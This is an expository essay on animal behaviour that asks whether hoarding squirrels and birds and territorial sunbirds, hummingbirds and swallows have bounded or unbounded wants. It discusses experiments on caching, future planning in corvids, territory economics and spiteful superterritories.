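Like theft, spoilage could justify storing extra food, but spruce cones in a Yukon midden remain edible for several years. *Does caching strategy vary with microclimate in endangered Mt. Graham red squirrels?* describes a general preference among squirrels for storing food that is less likely to spoil.

Forgetting is a more plausible reason to store extra food for an animal with thousands of separate caches than for a squirrel with a single larder. Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Food & Feeding* cites two estimates of how many nuts grey squirrels recover after burying them one at a time. Jacobs reported as many as 95%, but Steele and Smallwood found that the figure could fall to 26% in years when trees produced a lot of nuts. Squirrels' memories are presumably no worse in those years. They have more nuts than they need and leave some in the ground, so a low recovery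 rate is often a result of storing extra food rather than a reason to do it.

#### Uncertain winters and the breeding season

Cone crops fail for years at a time and stored cones keep, so much of what looks like surplus after one winter may be food for the next. This is a good explanation of why large larders evolved, but the results above count against the idea that a squirrel decides how much to harvest by insuring itself against bad years. If it did, it would need fewer new cones when it already had several thousand old ones, yet squirrels with more old cones did not harvest fewer new ones.

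Breeding can also use food beyond what survival requires, which helps explain why males store so much. Males chase females in late winter, when there is little to eat except stored cones. Females need the most energy later, while producing milk, when mushrooms and new cones may be available. *Sex-specific hoarding behavior in North American red squirrels* reports that females cut more cones than males but males store more, so the difference in larder size is not just due to males working harder at the harvest.

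Haines and colleagues' model predicted that a male three-quarters of the way up the range of larder sizes would father 0.4 more pups in a year than a male a quarter of the way up. That is a sizeable difference, since the typical male fathers two. However, the researchers found no clear evidence that more of those pups survived to 200 days. Females with larger stores of cones gave birth a few days earlier, but larger stores were associated with more surviving young only among females that bred early.

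These comparisons are correlations, and a healthy squirrel may be good at both storing food and finding mates. But they suggest that a squirrel, at least a male, can benefit from storing more food than it needs to survive the winter.

#### No stopping rule at all

Some animals may store whatever they are holding. O'Hagan, Donley and colleagues discovered this possibility by accident in *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* (2025). They were trying to train coal tits, small birds that store food in many scattered places, using peanut pieces soaked in bitter quinine as a penalty for wrong choices. The birds disliked the bitter pieces and finished 22% of them, compared with 71% of the ordinary ones. But when they didn't finish a piece, they were as likely to store a bitter one as an ordinary one.

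In a second experiment with larger pieces, six birds stored 55% of the bitter nuts they picked up and 66% of the ordinary ones, even though they could have dropped the bitter nuts and fetched better ones from the table. Half an hour later, they went back for both kinds equally often and hid about two-thirds of the nuts they retrieved again. The three birds that learned to recognise bitter nuts by colour never picked one up, so they weren't collecting bad food on purpose. But once a bird had picked up a nut, the taste had little effect on whether the bird stored it.

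O'Hagan and colleagues call this behaviour compulsive and automatic. They suggest that a bird's motivation to store food stays high throughout autumn and winter, and that it eats only when its motivation to eat is even higher. After a few bites its hunger fades, and it stores the rest. Storing would then decline in midwinter because hungry birds eat what they find, even though their drive to store has not weakened.

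The experiments don't establish that much, because they varied the quality of the food and not the size of the store. Storing a bitter nut may also be sensible if the bird would otherwise have nothing to eat in January. But the hypothesis predicts that if coal tits are given unlimited food in late winter, when they have usually stopped storing, they should start again at once. O'Hagan and colleagues think that anyone with a bird feeder can already see this happening, but nobody has tested it properly.

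## Do food-storing animals act for the sake of future needs?

A coal tit that hides a nut in October may be better off in January, but it need not anticipate the winter. It may just have an urge to hide nuts. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can act for the sake of a need they do not currently feel, as when a person who has just finished lunch shops for dinner. On this view, other animals do things that help them later only because of a fixed pattern of behaviour or a present motive.

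Food storing by a hungry animal doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the animal's present hunger may be what makes it store. Researchers need an animal that wants one thing now and will want another later. They can create this difference by letting an animal eat its fill of one food, which lowers its appetite for that food more than for others. Psychologists call this specific satiety, and it helps to explain why people who can't eat any more pasta still want ice cream.

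### The urge to store

In 1999 Clayton and Dickinson fed western scrub-jays, North American birds of the crow family, powdered peanuts or powdered dog kibble, which the birds could eat but not store. They then gave the jays food they could store. The jays stored less than usual, and especially little of the food they had just eaten. So their storing followed their present appetite, as the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis predicts. But hunger was not the only motive, since jays with no suitable food stored stones.

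Thom and Clayton (2014), in *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, describe separate drives to eat and to store. The drive to store is fairly inflexible, and birds keep storing even if they never find out what happened to their food. But jays store less of a food if they repeatedly find it spoiled or stolen, as Clayton, Emery and Dickinson report in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*.

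A bird that stores food with a later meal in mind should care how soon it can recover it, because food left longer is more likely to rot or disappear. Thom and Clayton gave eight scrub-jays mealworms, which spoil quickly, and three trays to hide them in. They always returned one tray after an hour, another after 25 hours and the third after 49 hours. The birds showed no preference for the tray they got back first. In a second experiment with a single tray, jays hid an average of 5.2 worms when the tray was returned after seven minutes and 5.0 when it was returned after 26 hours. The jays may not have learned the schedule, but the results give no evidence that they stored food with a particular meal in mind.

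### Tomorrow's breakfast

The best-known evidence for foresight comes from an experiment by Raby and colleagues (2007). On six mornings, they confined each of eight scrub-jays to one of two compartments. One compartment always had breakfast, and the other had no food for the first two hours. The food was powdered, so the birds could not store it. On a single evening, the experimenters opened both compartments and gave the jays whole food items. The birds hid about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, although they were not hungry, according to *Time in mind* (2026).

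In a second version, both rooms had breakfast, but one room always had one kind of food and the other room another. The jays tended to store in each room the food they had not found there.

Correia and colleagues (2007) tested more directly whether scrub-jays store food for their present or future appetite. They let the birds fill up on one food before storing and on the other before recovering what they had stored. A jay full of peanuts when storing would want peanuts at recovery, so if it were acting for future needs, it should store them despite not wanting them now. On the first trial, the birds stored less of the food they had just eaten, as in the 1999 study. On the second and third trials, they switched to storing the food they would want later. Cheke and Clayton (2012) reported a similar result in Eurasian jays, which had to store food for two later occasions when they would want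 different foods.

### Foresight or memory?

The switch after the first trial weakens the claim that the jays were planning, because by then they had already recovered food once. A jay that finds a peanut just when it wants one may remember hiding it and become more inclined to hide peanuts, which requires a good memory but no thought of the future. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, note that this explanation also covers Cheke and Clayton's result.

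In *The evolution of foresight*, the psychologists Suddendorf and Corballis argued that animals are incapable of mental time travel, the ability to relive past events and imagine future ones. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, they objected that the scrub-jays had not shown a preference for storing food that would become more desirable later. A commentary, *First test, then judge future-oriented behaviour in animals* (2007), replied that some new results on chimpanzees suggested planning, and that nobody should dismiss an animal's abilities without testing them.

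Learning from recovery can't explain the breakfast experiment, because the birds stored food only once and had nothing to recover beforehand. The psychologist Shettleworth proposed that jays may simply prefer to store a food where they have not previously found it. This habit would be useful in the wild, because a thief that raided one place would not get all the food.

Amodio and colleagues designed a test to distinguish planning from a habit of spreading food evenly. Six Eurasian jays visited three rooms in rotation over nine days and found food on every other day. Suppose a bird visited room A on days 1, 4 and 7, room B on days 2, 5 and 8, and room C on days 3, 6 and 9, with food on the odd days. It would find food on two of its three visits to A and to C, but on only one of its visits to B. A jay that spreads its food evenly should therefore store most in B. But if the pattern continues,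 the bird will have no food in A on day 10, food in B on day 11, and no food in C on day 12. A jay that plans should store in A, and perhaps C, but not in B.

The jays' choices didn't clearly match either planning or the spreading habit. One of them, Quito, hid nine nuts in the first room, eight in the second and eight in the third. In the statistical comparison, equal storing in all three rooms had a probability of 0.72, against 0.16 for the spreading habit and 0.002 for planning. An earlier version with two kinds of food also supported neither explanation. However, the visits lasted only 15 minutes, compared with two hours in the breakfast experiment, and the pattern was harder to learn. With six birds and one test each, the experimenters could have missed anything but a very large effect.

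Attempts to repeat the breakfast experiment have not settled the matter. Martin and colleagues tried it with six Canada jays, and *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports that the scrub-jay result did not replicate. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, suggest that six birds may have been too few. They simulated 28 experiments on food-storing birds. With the original numbers of birds, only about half of the simulated experiments reproduced the statistical significance of the main results. With ten times as many, 85–90% did. Small samples also weaken the case for planning, because if experiments often miss real effects, a larger share of the positive results will be flukes.

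Clayton, who had run many of the original jay experiments, helped to build a model that does not include mental time travel. The simulated birds get hungry, remember what they hid, where and how long ago, and tend to repeat what worked. Being hungry near a possible hiding place also makes them slightly more inclined to store food there. These rules are enough to explain the breakfast result. A jay that spends several hungry mornings in one room becomes inclined to store food there, and does so when it gets the chance, without having to expect another hungry morning.

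The model reproduced the results of all 28 experiments, including 11 on planning, at least as well as a rival model in which birds replay past events to decide what to do. So the jays may still plan, but the results can be explained without planning. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) calls the evidence for planning in animals highly controversial. It reports that, outside the crow family, squirrel monkeys passed a test of acting against a present desire, while rats and rhesus macaques failed.

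### Ravens that save tools and tokens

Jays naturally store food, so any foresight they have might apply only to storing. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, therefore gave ravens two tasks that wild ravens don't face. Five hand-raised birds, four in each task, learned to open a box of food with a stone and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. The bottle cap was a token, which is close to a general-purpose resource because its only use is to get something else. But these tokens could be exchanged for only one kind of reward, so they were less general-purpose than money.

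The ravens then chose from a tray holding three useless objects and either the stone or the token, and had to wait 15 minutes before they could use their choice. They took 143 of the 144 tokens on offer and later traded 78% of them. When the wait was 17 hours, they chose and used the stone in 16 of 18 trials and the token in 23 of 24. The experimenters offered at most three tokens at a time, so the experiment could not show how many would be enough for the ravens.

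Kabadayi and Osvath also added a small piece of food to the tray. The ravens chose the stone or token over the food in about 73% of trials with a 15-minute wait, and in every trial when they could use the item immediately. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the delay should have made no difference if the ravens simply liked the item. Habit also seemed an unlikely explanation, because every raven picked the useful object on its first trial in each task.

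Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that a fairly simple learning process can produce the same pattern. In the model, an animal learns how valuable it is to perform behaviour B in situation S, written v, and how valuable it is to be in situation S at all, written w. When the behaviour leads to a new situation S′, both values move towards the value of S′:

$$\Delta v_{S \to B} = \alpha_v\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S \to B})$$

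$$\Delta w_S = \alpha_w\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S)$$

Here u is the inborn value of a situation, such as having food, and the two α terms set the speed of learning. If the food reward is worth 6 and both learning rates are 0.2, as in Lind's simulations, and we ignore the effort involved, the first trade raises the value of meeting the person from 0 to 1.2. On the second trade, the token leads to meeting the person, which is already worth 1.2, so the token's value rises from 0 to 0.24. After 35 trades, the number the ravens had in training, the token is worth 5.98, well above a small piece of food worth 2.

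So a raven could take the token because it has come to find tokens attractive, without thinking about the later trade. Training alone could explain the correct first choices, especially as the ravens had learned that the other objects were useless. The simulations also reproduced the effect of delay, because a correct choice brought food less regularly when the birds had to wait. Without the w values, the simulated ravens increasingly took the small piece of food instead.

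Replying to earlier critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where the animal has no predisposition. Lind points out that the simulated animals meet this definition even though they can't imagine a future.

Researchers from both sides of the dispute, including Clayton and Suddendorf, then designed and preregistered a harder test. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues taught crows to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each with its own apparatus. A crow saw one apparatus with meat in it, waited five minutes in another room, and then chose among the three tools, a ball and a piece of apple. Ten minutes later, it could return to the apparatus. The stick had always been the right tool in training for this sequence, but in the test the right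 tool was the stone or the hook. A crow that took the object it most associated with food should have chosen the stick.

Four of the nine crows reached the test. Three of them chose correctly in nine, seven and seven trials out of ten, and the fourth in three, when guessing would give two. Boeckle and colleagues consider associative learning an unlikely explanation but can't exclude it, since seeing an apparatus might have temporarily made the tool that works it more attractive. They suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow, which should then take the apple if it understands what the tool is for.

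Even a clear success on that test would not refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. A crow that wants meat now will probably still want it in ten minutes, so it can prepare for a future event without acting for a future need. The jay experiments test for action towards future needs more directly, but learning can explain their results more easily.

### What the dispute changes

The jay experiments mostly concern which food a bird stores and where, but a surplus depends on how much it stores. A jay could store food because of an urge that involves no foresight, and still use foresight to choose the place. So even if jays do foresee tomorrow's breakfast, foresight may not determine the size of their stores.

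If storing is mainly an urge, the hoards of jays, squirrels and voles are evidence that natural selection converges on resource-seeking, not that reasoning does. Learning can also make a resource attractive without foresight. For example, if a raven could exchange a token for food when hungry and for water when thirsty, it could learn to take the token in both states. An animal could therefore come to seek a general-purpose resource more persistently than a specialised one without representing what that resource is for.

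Foresight would most affect when an animal stops storing food. A jay that stored food because it expected to be hungry could stop once it expected to have enough. One acting only on an urge would need some other signal to stop, such as regaining lost weight, which seems to end hoarding in laboratory rats.

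## What limits the size of a territory?

A jay can bury another nut without taking anything from its neighbour, but an animal that wants a larger territory (an area it defends against others) usually has to push another animal back. So when a territory stops growing, its owner may have all the space it wants, or only as much as it can hold. Biologists have tried to find out which by working out what animals gain from territories and what they give up to defend them.

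### When food is worth defending

Brown (1964), in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, argued that selection favours defending a resource when two conditions are met. First, animals must compete for the resource, which they do when there is less of it than would be ideal. Second, the resource must be economically defendable, meaning that the benefit of excluding rivals outweighs the time and energy spent, the opportunities missed and the risk of injury.

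Brandt's cormorants nest on cliffs and islands and catch all their food at sea. No cormorant can keep the others off a stretch of ocean, however hard they compete for fish, so they defend only the nest and a few feet of bare ground around it. Sage grouse feed on land and could defend their food, but the population Brown discusses had plenty for all in the breeding season, so a male would have wasted energy guarding a feeding area. The males instead fought over places on a shared display ground, where the dominant ones got 74% of the 174 matings observers recorded.

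Very sparse food isn't worth defending either, because an animal can use more energy patrolling an area than the food there provides. Animals should therefore defend food mainly when it is neither very sparse nor very plentiful.

Brown's explanation is about why territorial behaviour evolved, so it doesn't require an animal to weigh anything up. Selection could have made cormorants aggressive near their nests and tolerant at sea. But some birds defend their food in one season and share it in another, so something in the bird must respond to conditions that affect the benefits and drawbacks of defence.

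### Why the best size is finite

As a territory grows, each extra piece of ground tends to be less useful to its owner, because an animal can eat only so much. Defending the territory also takes more effort, since the owner has a longer boundary to patrol and more intruders to chase. According to the 1988 Stanford essay *Optimally Foraging Hummers*, the best size for a feeding territory is the one with the largest gap between the energy it provides and the energy its owner uses for feeding and defence.

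For illustration, suppose that an animal's net benefit from a territory of area A is

$$N(A) = 100\,\frac{dA}{1 + dA} - cA$$

Here d is the amount of food per unit of area, and c is the cost of defending each unit. The first term is the value of the food, which rises towards 100 but never reaches it. If d is 1 and c is 25, a territory of 1 unit provides food worth 50 and costs 25 to defend, leaving a net benefit of 25. The net benefit falls to about 17 at 2 units and to zero at 3 units.

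Any territory smaller than 3 units is better than none, but the best size is 1 unit. An owner with 1 unit could still use more food, but defending a second unit would take 25 and add food worth only 17. This is therefore a case of bounded capability.

With a little calculus, the best size comes out as

$$A^* = \frac{\sqrt{100d/c} - 1}{d}$$

If rivals become scarce and the cost of defence falls from 25 to 6.25, the best territory grows from 1 unit to 3. As the cost approaches zero, the best territory grows without limit, because extra food always has some value in this formula. An animal with no use for food beyond a certain amount would stop expanding its territory once it supplied that amount, even if defence had no cost.

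More food can lead an animal to take up a territory or to give up part of the one it has. With a quarter as much food per unit of area, no territory is worth defending, while with four times as much, the best size shrinks from 1 unit to 0.75. Holy Cross' *Modeling Resource Competition*, a set of lecture notes, presents two models by the ecologist Schoener that differ in how benefits increase with territory size and lead to very different conclusions about whether territories should be larger in rich habitats or poor ones. So we can't tell what an owner wants just because its territory shrank when food became more plentiful.

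The formula also compares having a territory with having no food at all, but many animals can instead feed among their rivals without defending a territory.

### The sunbird's daily budget

The golden-winged sunbird weighs 15 grams and drinks nectar in the highlands of Kenya. Outside the breeding season, males sometimes defend patches of a flowering mint and sometimes share them. Gill and Wolf's 1975 study of these birds became the textbook example of economic defendability. In an interview with Sridhar (2020), *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975*, Gill recalled that they had set out to measure the costs and benefits of behaviour more generally and had probably not planned a study of territory.

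In the usual textbook figures, a sunbird uses 1,000 calories an hour to forage, 400 to sit and 3,000 to chase intruders. These are small calories, a thousandth of the ones on food labels. Holy Cross gives the original foraging figure as 1,027 and the same figures for sitting and chasing. Gill and Wolf estimated these figures from studies of other birds rather than measuring them in sunbirds. Three years later, in *Comparative Foraging Efficiencies of Some Montane Sunbirds in Kenya* (1978), they used an estimate for a larger sunbird that works out at about 1,150 calories an hour for the golden-winged sunbird, so the textbook foraging figure may be slightly low.

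A sunbird needs about 13,000 calories a day. It takes about 1.5 seconds to visit a flower, and each microlitre of nectar contains 0.7 calories. If flowers hold 1 microlitre each, the bird has to visit about 18,600 of them, which takes 7.7 hours of its ten-hour day. If they hold 2 microlitres each, it needs half that time.

Rivals drain the flowers that nobody defends. An owner that keeps them away finds more nectar in each flower, so it finishes foraging sooner and can sit for longer. Each hour it spends sitting instead of foraging saves 600 calories. An hour of chasing uses 2,600 calories more than an hour of sitting, but the energy budgets that Holy Cross reproduces imply only about 14 to 18 minutes of chasing a day. At 17 minutes, defence uses roughly 730 calories more than sitting would. The table shows whether the owner saves more than that by foraging less, if defence raises the nectar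 in each flower by half.

| Nectar per flower, shared and defended | Foraging time saved | Calories saved | Extra calories spent on defence | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 microlitres | 2.6 hours | 1,550 | 730 | 820 |
| 2 and 3 microlitres | 1.3 hours | 770 | 730 | 40 |
| 4 and 6 microlitres | 0.6 hours | 390 | 730 | −340 |

Defence increases the nectar supply by the same proportion in all three cases, but it is worthwhile only when the flowers hold fairly little nectar, because a bird that can already feed itself in two hours would save little time by defending them.

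In *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors* (1979), Gill and Wolf measured how much nectar territorial males protect by defending it. They marked up to 100 flower heads in each patch, recorded every bird that visited them over four hours, and calculated how much nectar each visitor took. Territorial males lost 8% of the available nectar to other birds, while males without territories lost between 36% and 46%. This measurement is useful because few studies of territorial hummingbirds have checked whether owners have their food to themselves, as *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* points out.

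Most of the data on territorial males came from 1973, a dry year with few flowers. In 1975, a wetter year, males got 2.7 microlitres per flower without defending a territory. Gill and Wolf calculated that a territory would then have to provide at least 4.0 microlitres per flower to be worthwhile, or 5.5 if the bird had to spend 3% of its time on defence instead of 2%. Even without competitors, males would have averaged only 4.4, so defence would have been marginal at best, and the birds generally didn't defend territories. On occasional days when shared flowers yielded only 1 to 1.5 microlitres, some males did become territorial.

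Sunbirds also abandoned their territories when the flowers held too little nectar. Just before leaving, territorial males were getting less than 2 microlitres per flower. So the birds behaved much as Brown's theory would predict at both extremes, although the two years differed in other ways too. For example, there were more insects in 1975, and sunbirds eat insects.

### Meeting a need or gaining as much as possible

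The sunbird calculation assumes that the bird needs a fixed amount of energy and benefits from getting it with less effort. Another bird might benefit from every extra calorie. Schoener and the ecologist Hixon distinguished between "time minimisers", which meet a fixed need as quickly as possible, and "energy maximisers", which gather as much as they can in the time available. If flowers become richer, a time minimiser should finish feeding earlier, while an energy maximiser should keep feeding and gain weight.

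Pyke (1979) used data on golden-winged sunbirds to test four aims, including gaining as much energy as possible and using as little as possible. The birds' territories and use of time best fitted the aim of meeting the day's needs while using the least energy. This suggests a bounded motive, at least outside the breeding season. Gill and Wolf also found that males spent less time foraging where there was more nectar, as expected if they had a daily need to meet. But Gill and Wolf noted that birds could build up reserves by feeding for longer than necessary, so the limit need not be exactly one day's energy.

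Rufous hummingbirds on migration seem to want more than that. They fly about 2,000 miles from the Pacific Northwest to southern Mexico, stopping on the way to defend patches of flowers and put on fat. Carpenter, Paton and Hixon weighed them by replacing a bird's usual perch with one attached to a sensitive scale. According to Stanford, the birds adjusted the size of their territories by trial and error until they were gaining as much weight per day as they could.

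Hixon, Carpenter and Paton also covered half the flowers in a territory with cloth, and the owner expanded it. The bird was therefore tracking its nectar in some way, rather than defending a fixed area. But this experiment doesn't show whether the bird was a maximiser, because a bird with a fixed need would also have to expand after losing half its food.

Even these hummingbirds don't gain weight indefinitely. In *A New Function for Torpor* (1988), Carpenter and Hixon report that the birds typically arrive weighing about 3.3 grams, gain 1.2 to 2.3 grams in about a week, and leave. One young male reached 4.6 grams, a normal weight for departure, and flew south the next morning, abandoning a territory of more than 3,000 flowers. He had been gaining weight as fast as possible to reach a limited amount of fuel, but someone who watched him for only two days might have concluded that he could never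 have enough nectar.

That male spent only about a third of his time feeding and 3% chasing intruders. Sitting is therefore weak evidence that a bird has had enough, since even a maximiser may have to wait for its last meal to digest. On his final night he went into torpor, letting his body temperature drop, although he was already fat. Carpenter and Hixon calculate that this saved about a tenth of his fat reserve.

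Before the young male rufous hummingbird took over the territory, it belonged to a Costa's hummingbird, which he drove out. The Costa's hummingbird gained about as much weight by day as the rufous but lost much more overnight. It put on only 0.38 grams in six days, while the rufous put on 1.17 grams in five. The records for the Costa's hummingbird are patchier, but they suggest that two birds can build up very different reserves on the same territory.

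### Enough food or too many neighbours?

The effects of food and rivals on territory size are hard to separate because food attracts rivals. If territories are small where food is plentiful, the owners may need less space, or they may face too many intruders to hold more. Sanderlings, which are small wading birds, had smaller territories where food was more abundant and where intruders were more numerous. When researchers controlled for the link between food and intruders, only intruders still predicted territory size. A similar study of New Holland honeyeaters found that only food did.

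Experiments that add rivals give clearer evidence. In two species of reef fish, territories shrank when experimenters added competitors but not when they changed the food supply. Black-chinned hummingbirds also held smaller territories when experimenters increased intrusions and kept food constant.

In *Food availability, intrusion pressure and territory size*, Eberhard and Ewald (1994) controlled the food supply of Anna's hummingbirds with patches of 20 electrically operated flowers. They measured territory size by how far from the centre the owner usually began a chase. At first, each patch produced two to three times as much food as its owner needed. Under these conditions, owners that faced more intruders defended smaller areas, and small differences in food had no clear effect on territory size.

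Eberhard and Ewald then reduced the food supply to one patch in each pair. Owners with less food defended larger areas where intrusions were frequent, but the amount of food had no clear effect where intrusions were rare. The experimenters didn't control the intruders directly, so another difference between sites could explain part of the pattern.

These owners already had more food than they needed, but they still defended larger areas when there were fewer intruders. There was almost no nectar outside the patches, so defending a larger area need not mean the owner wanted more food. A hummingbird that chases an intruder several metres from the nearest flower may just be stopping it before it can feed. When intruders arrive one after another, long chases leave the flowers unguarded, so the owner does better to stay close. The size of the defended area can therefore change a lot while the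 amount of food the bird is trying to keep stays the same.

#### Fifty-two years in a New Hampshire forest

Forest-breeding songbirds use their territories for nesting and mating as well as food. *Territory Sizes and Patterns of Habitat Use by Forest Birds* (Zammarelli, Ayres and colleagues, 2024) analysed maps of the territories of seven species in a 10-hectare plot at Hubbard Brook, New Hampshire. Observers had made the maps in 52 breeding seasons between 1969 and 2021, mainly by noting where neighbouring males sang back at each other.

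In all seven species, territories were smaller in years with more birds of the same species. When numbers doubled from a low level, expected territory size fell by 33% to 62%, depending on the species. Territories shrank about as much in popular areas as in unpopular ones, so Zammarelli and colleagues found no clear sign that dominant birds kept large territories in the best parts of the forest while others squeezed in elsewhere.

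Some of this shrinkage was unavoidable, because twice as many territories can't fit into a full plot without getting smaller. The sparse years are more informative, because a bird with a fixed need for space could have kept a territory of the usual size and left the rest of the forest empty.

American redstarts, which are small warblers, did not do that. When there were about five pairs in the plot, the average territory covered about 1.5 hectares. With 21 pairs, it covered about 0.36 hectares. The territories totaled nearly 8 hectares in both cases, so the redstarts spread out over roughly the same area regardless of their number.

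Least flycatchers, which cluster together, had the least flexible territories of the seven species. In years with about 11 pairs, their territories averaged 0.43 hectares and together covered less than half the plot. Birds at the edge of a cluster may have had room to expand without pushing back another flycatcher, though the forest beyond may not have suited them.

Another weakness of these comparisons is that the supply of insects at Hubbard Brook varies from year to year, with more than 20 times as many caterpillars in the best years as in the worst. If birds were scarce when insects were scarce, each pair might have needed more space to find the same amount of food.

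#### What happens when neighbours disappear

Removing neighbours avoids this problem because it makes room without making insects scarcer. It is also close to the free second plate of pasta. In one population of great tits, Both and Visser (2000) removed some of the birds, and Sillett, Rodenhouse and Holmes (2004) did the same with black-throated blue warblers. Zammarelli and colleagues report that in both experiments the remaining birds gained larger territories and bred more successfully.

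So the birds had stopped expanding because their neighbours held them back, not because they had all the space they wanted. They also seem to have benefited from the change, which makes it harder to call the extra space surplus. But some of the benefit may have come from having fewer neighbours, which leaves a bird with less fighting to do and more time to feed its young.

However, the experiments don't show that the birds would keep expanding forever. In the formula above, the best territory size triples when the effort of defence falls to a quarter, even though each extra piece of ground is worth less than the last. To find the limit, an experimenter would have to keep removing neighbours until the remaining birds left good habitat unclaimed. If they left it unclaimed even where defence took almost no effort, we could conclude that they had enough.

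Breeding can also increase how much territory an animal needs. Near the Rocky Mountain Biological Laboratory in Colorado, hummingbirds were rare in 1986 and nectar was extremely plentiful. Males could have fed themselves with a small territory or none, but territories were larger than usual. Stanford suggests that males were trying to improve their chances of finding a mate. Brown had also suggested that an aggressive bird might gain by keeping others from breeding, which could favour territories larger than the owner needs.

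On Mount Kenya, male scarlet-tufted malachite sunbirds defend giant lobelias for their nectar. *Nectar and flower production of Lobelia telekii inflorescences* (1996) reports that males that later attracted mates defended about twice as many flowers as males that did not breed. Some territories seemed large enough for a pair and others only for a single bird. The males with small territories could apparently have claimed more lobelias without fighting a rival for them, because some were undefended. These males may have been too weak to keep a larger territory, or they may have wanted only enough for one bird.

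## Do animals ever hold more territory than they can use?

The sunbirds that left lobelias undefended on Mount Kenya may have had all they wanted, but some animals defend things they never use. A pair of tree swallows raises its young in a single hole, yet some pairs drive other swallows away from several. A territory larger than its owner needs is called a superterritory. In 1977 the biologist Verner proposed that an animal may defend one because this stops others of its species from breeding, so its own young make up a larger share of the next generation.

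If Verner was right, animals compete for territory much as they would for relative position, where no fixed amount is enough. Each additional rival that an animal kept from breeding would increase its own share of the next generation, so selection could favour expansion long after the animal had all the food, nest sites and mates it could use.

### Why selection rarely favours spite

Biologists call behavior spiteful if it harms both the animal itself and others, whatever the animal feels. Suppose that 100 pairs of birds would each raise five young, but one pair puts effort into defending a second nest site and so keeps another pair from breeding. The spiteful pair's young will face fewer competitors, but so will the young of the 98 other pairs that still breed. These "cheaters" end up ahead of the spiteful pair because they put no effort into defending a second site.

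Spite can still spread if the defender does better than the average of all the others, including the pair that raised nothing. The other 99 pairs raise 490 young between them, or 4.95 each. So the spiteful pair beats the average only if the extra defence reduces its own brood by less than 0.05 young, or 1%. With N pairs and B young prevented, the reduction has to be smaller than

$$\frac{B}{N-1}$$

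In a population of ten pairs, the limit rises to 0.56 young, so spite is more plausible where there are very few animals.

Spite also works better once it is common. If 20 of the 100 pairs are spiteful and each excludes one of the other 80, those 80 pairs raise an average of only 3.75 young. A spiteful pair would then raise more young than that average even if defence meant raising one fewer chick. But spite has to become common first, and newcomers from places without it keep making it rarer. The biologist Rothstein concluded in 1979 that superterritories could evolve only in small populations that few outsiders join, and only if defending the extra resources takes little effort.

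### Tree swallows and their spare boxes

Tree swallows have to nest in holes and readily use nest boxes, so researchers can control the number and location of nest sites. In 1979 Harris reported that some pairs defended more than one box. He argued that these pairs held superterritories, because they did not need the extra boxes and other swallows could have bred in them.

Robertson and Gibbs (1982), in *Superterritoriality in Tree Swallows*, tested a simpler explanation that Harris had also considered. A swallow may defend a certain amount of space around its nest, whatever that space contains. If there are several nest boxes in that space, the bird would keep others out of all of them.

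Robertson and Gibbs tested swallows in two Ontario hayfields just before egg-laying, when the birds defend nest sites most fiercely. Some nest boxes stood in rows about 25 metres apart. Others stood in groups of six, with one box in the middle and the rest in a spiral 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 metres from it. Six of the pairs they tested had at least one empty box within 3.5 metres of their own, and seven had none within 14 metres. They put a stuffed male swallow on a pole 6, 8 or 10 metres from each pair's box and counted how often the pair dived at it in three minutes.

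The pairs with spare boxes did not defend a larger area. When the stuffed bird was 6 metres away, five of the six pairs with spare boxes dived at it, as did six of the seven without. At 8 and 10 metres, only one or two pairs in each group responded. The pairs with spare boxes also did not defend those boxes in particular. They dived no more often when the stuffed bird was on the side with the empty boxes, about 2 metres from the nearest one, than when it was on the other sides, more than 4 metres from any of them.

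Robertson and Gibbs studied only 13 pairs, so they could have missed a moderate difference. Their results are also better evidence about what swallows respond to than about why selection gave them a territory of that size. Swallows could in principle have inherited the habit of defending everything within 6 or 8 metres, whatever is there, because it kept rivals from breeding. Robertson and Gibbs thought this unlikely because so many outsiders join tree swallow populations. In four studies, between 55% and 63% of the birds had no leg bands from earlier years, so most of them had presumably hatched elsewhere.

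Harris replied in 1985, and Robertson, Gibbs and Stutchbury called the question still unresolved. They argued that the conditions for superterritories do not occur in tree swallows, and reported that fights can be dangerous. In 1985, in a population of about 60 pairs, they caught nine birds with injuries, mostly bare, bruised patches on the head and neck. Over two years they also found three swallows dead in nest boxes with similar injuries.

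Robertson and Gibbs had earlier accepted that defending extra boxes was probably only a small burden on a swallow. But by the formula above, spite in a population of 60 pairs stops being worthwhile once defending a spare box raises the risk of losing the whole brood by more than about 1.7 percentage points. We can't tell from the injuries how much risk defending a spare box adds, because many of the fights may have been over the nest itself.

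A pair may have good reasons to keep other swallows away from boxes it doesn't need. Neighbours might compete with it for food, mate with the female or try to take over the nest. The pair would then have a use for the space around its nest, even though the spare boxes were surplus.

### Hummingbirds that defend a place to court

A territory can look useless because an observer is measuring the wrong benefit. Armstrong (1987), in *Economics of Breeding Territoriality in Male Calliope Hummingbirds*, studied six territories in a strip of meadow in British Columbia. In May, the males could have obtained nectar faster from undefended bushes nearby. By June, the flowers on their territories held so little nectar that a bird would have used more energy hovering at them than it gained. The males fed on a slope outside the meadow but kept defending their territories.

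In mid-May, while the territories still had useful nectar, Armstrong covered all the flowering bushes on two of them with plastic sheeting. The two owners stopped feeding there, and the share of time they spent elsewhere rose from 3% to 15%. But neither owner left or enlarged his territory. One often fed from undefended bushes within 25 metres but did not extend his boundary to include them.

Migrating rufous hummingbirds expanded their territories when they lost half their flowers, as expected if they were defending a food supply. Anna's hummingbirds outside the breeding season gave up their territories within two days when an experimenter removed the feeders. By contrast, male calliope hummingbirds stayed for 15 days while their bushes were covered, and for about 25 more days after the flowers had finished.

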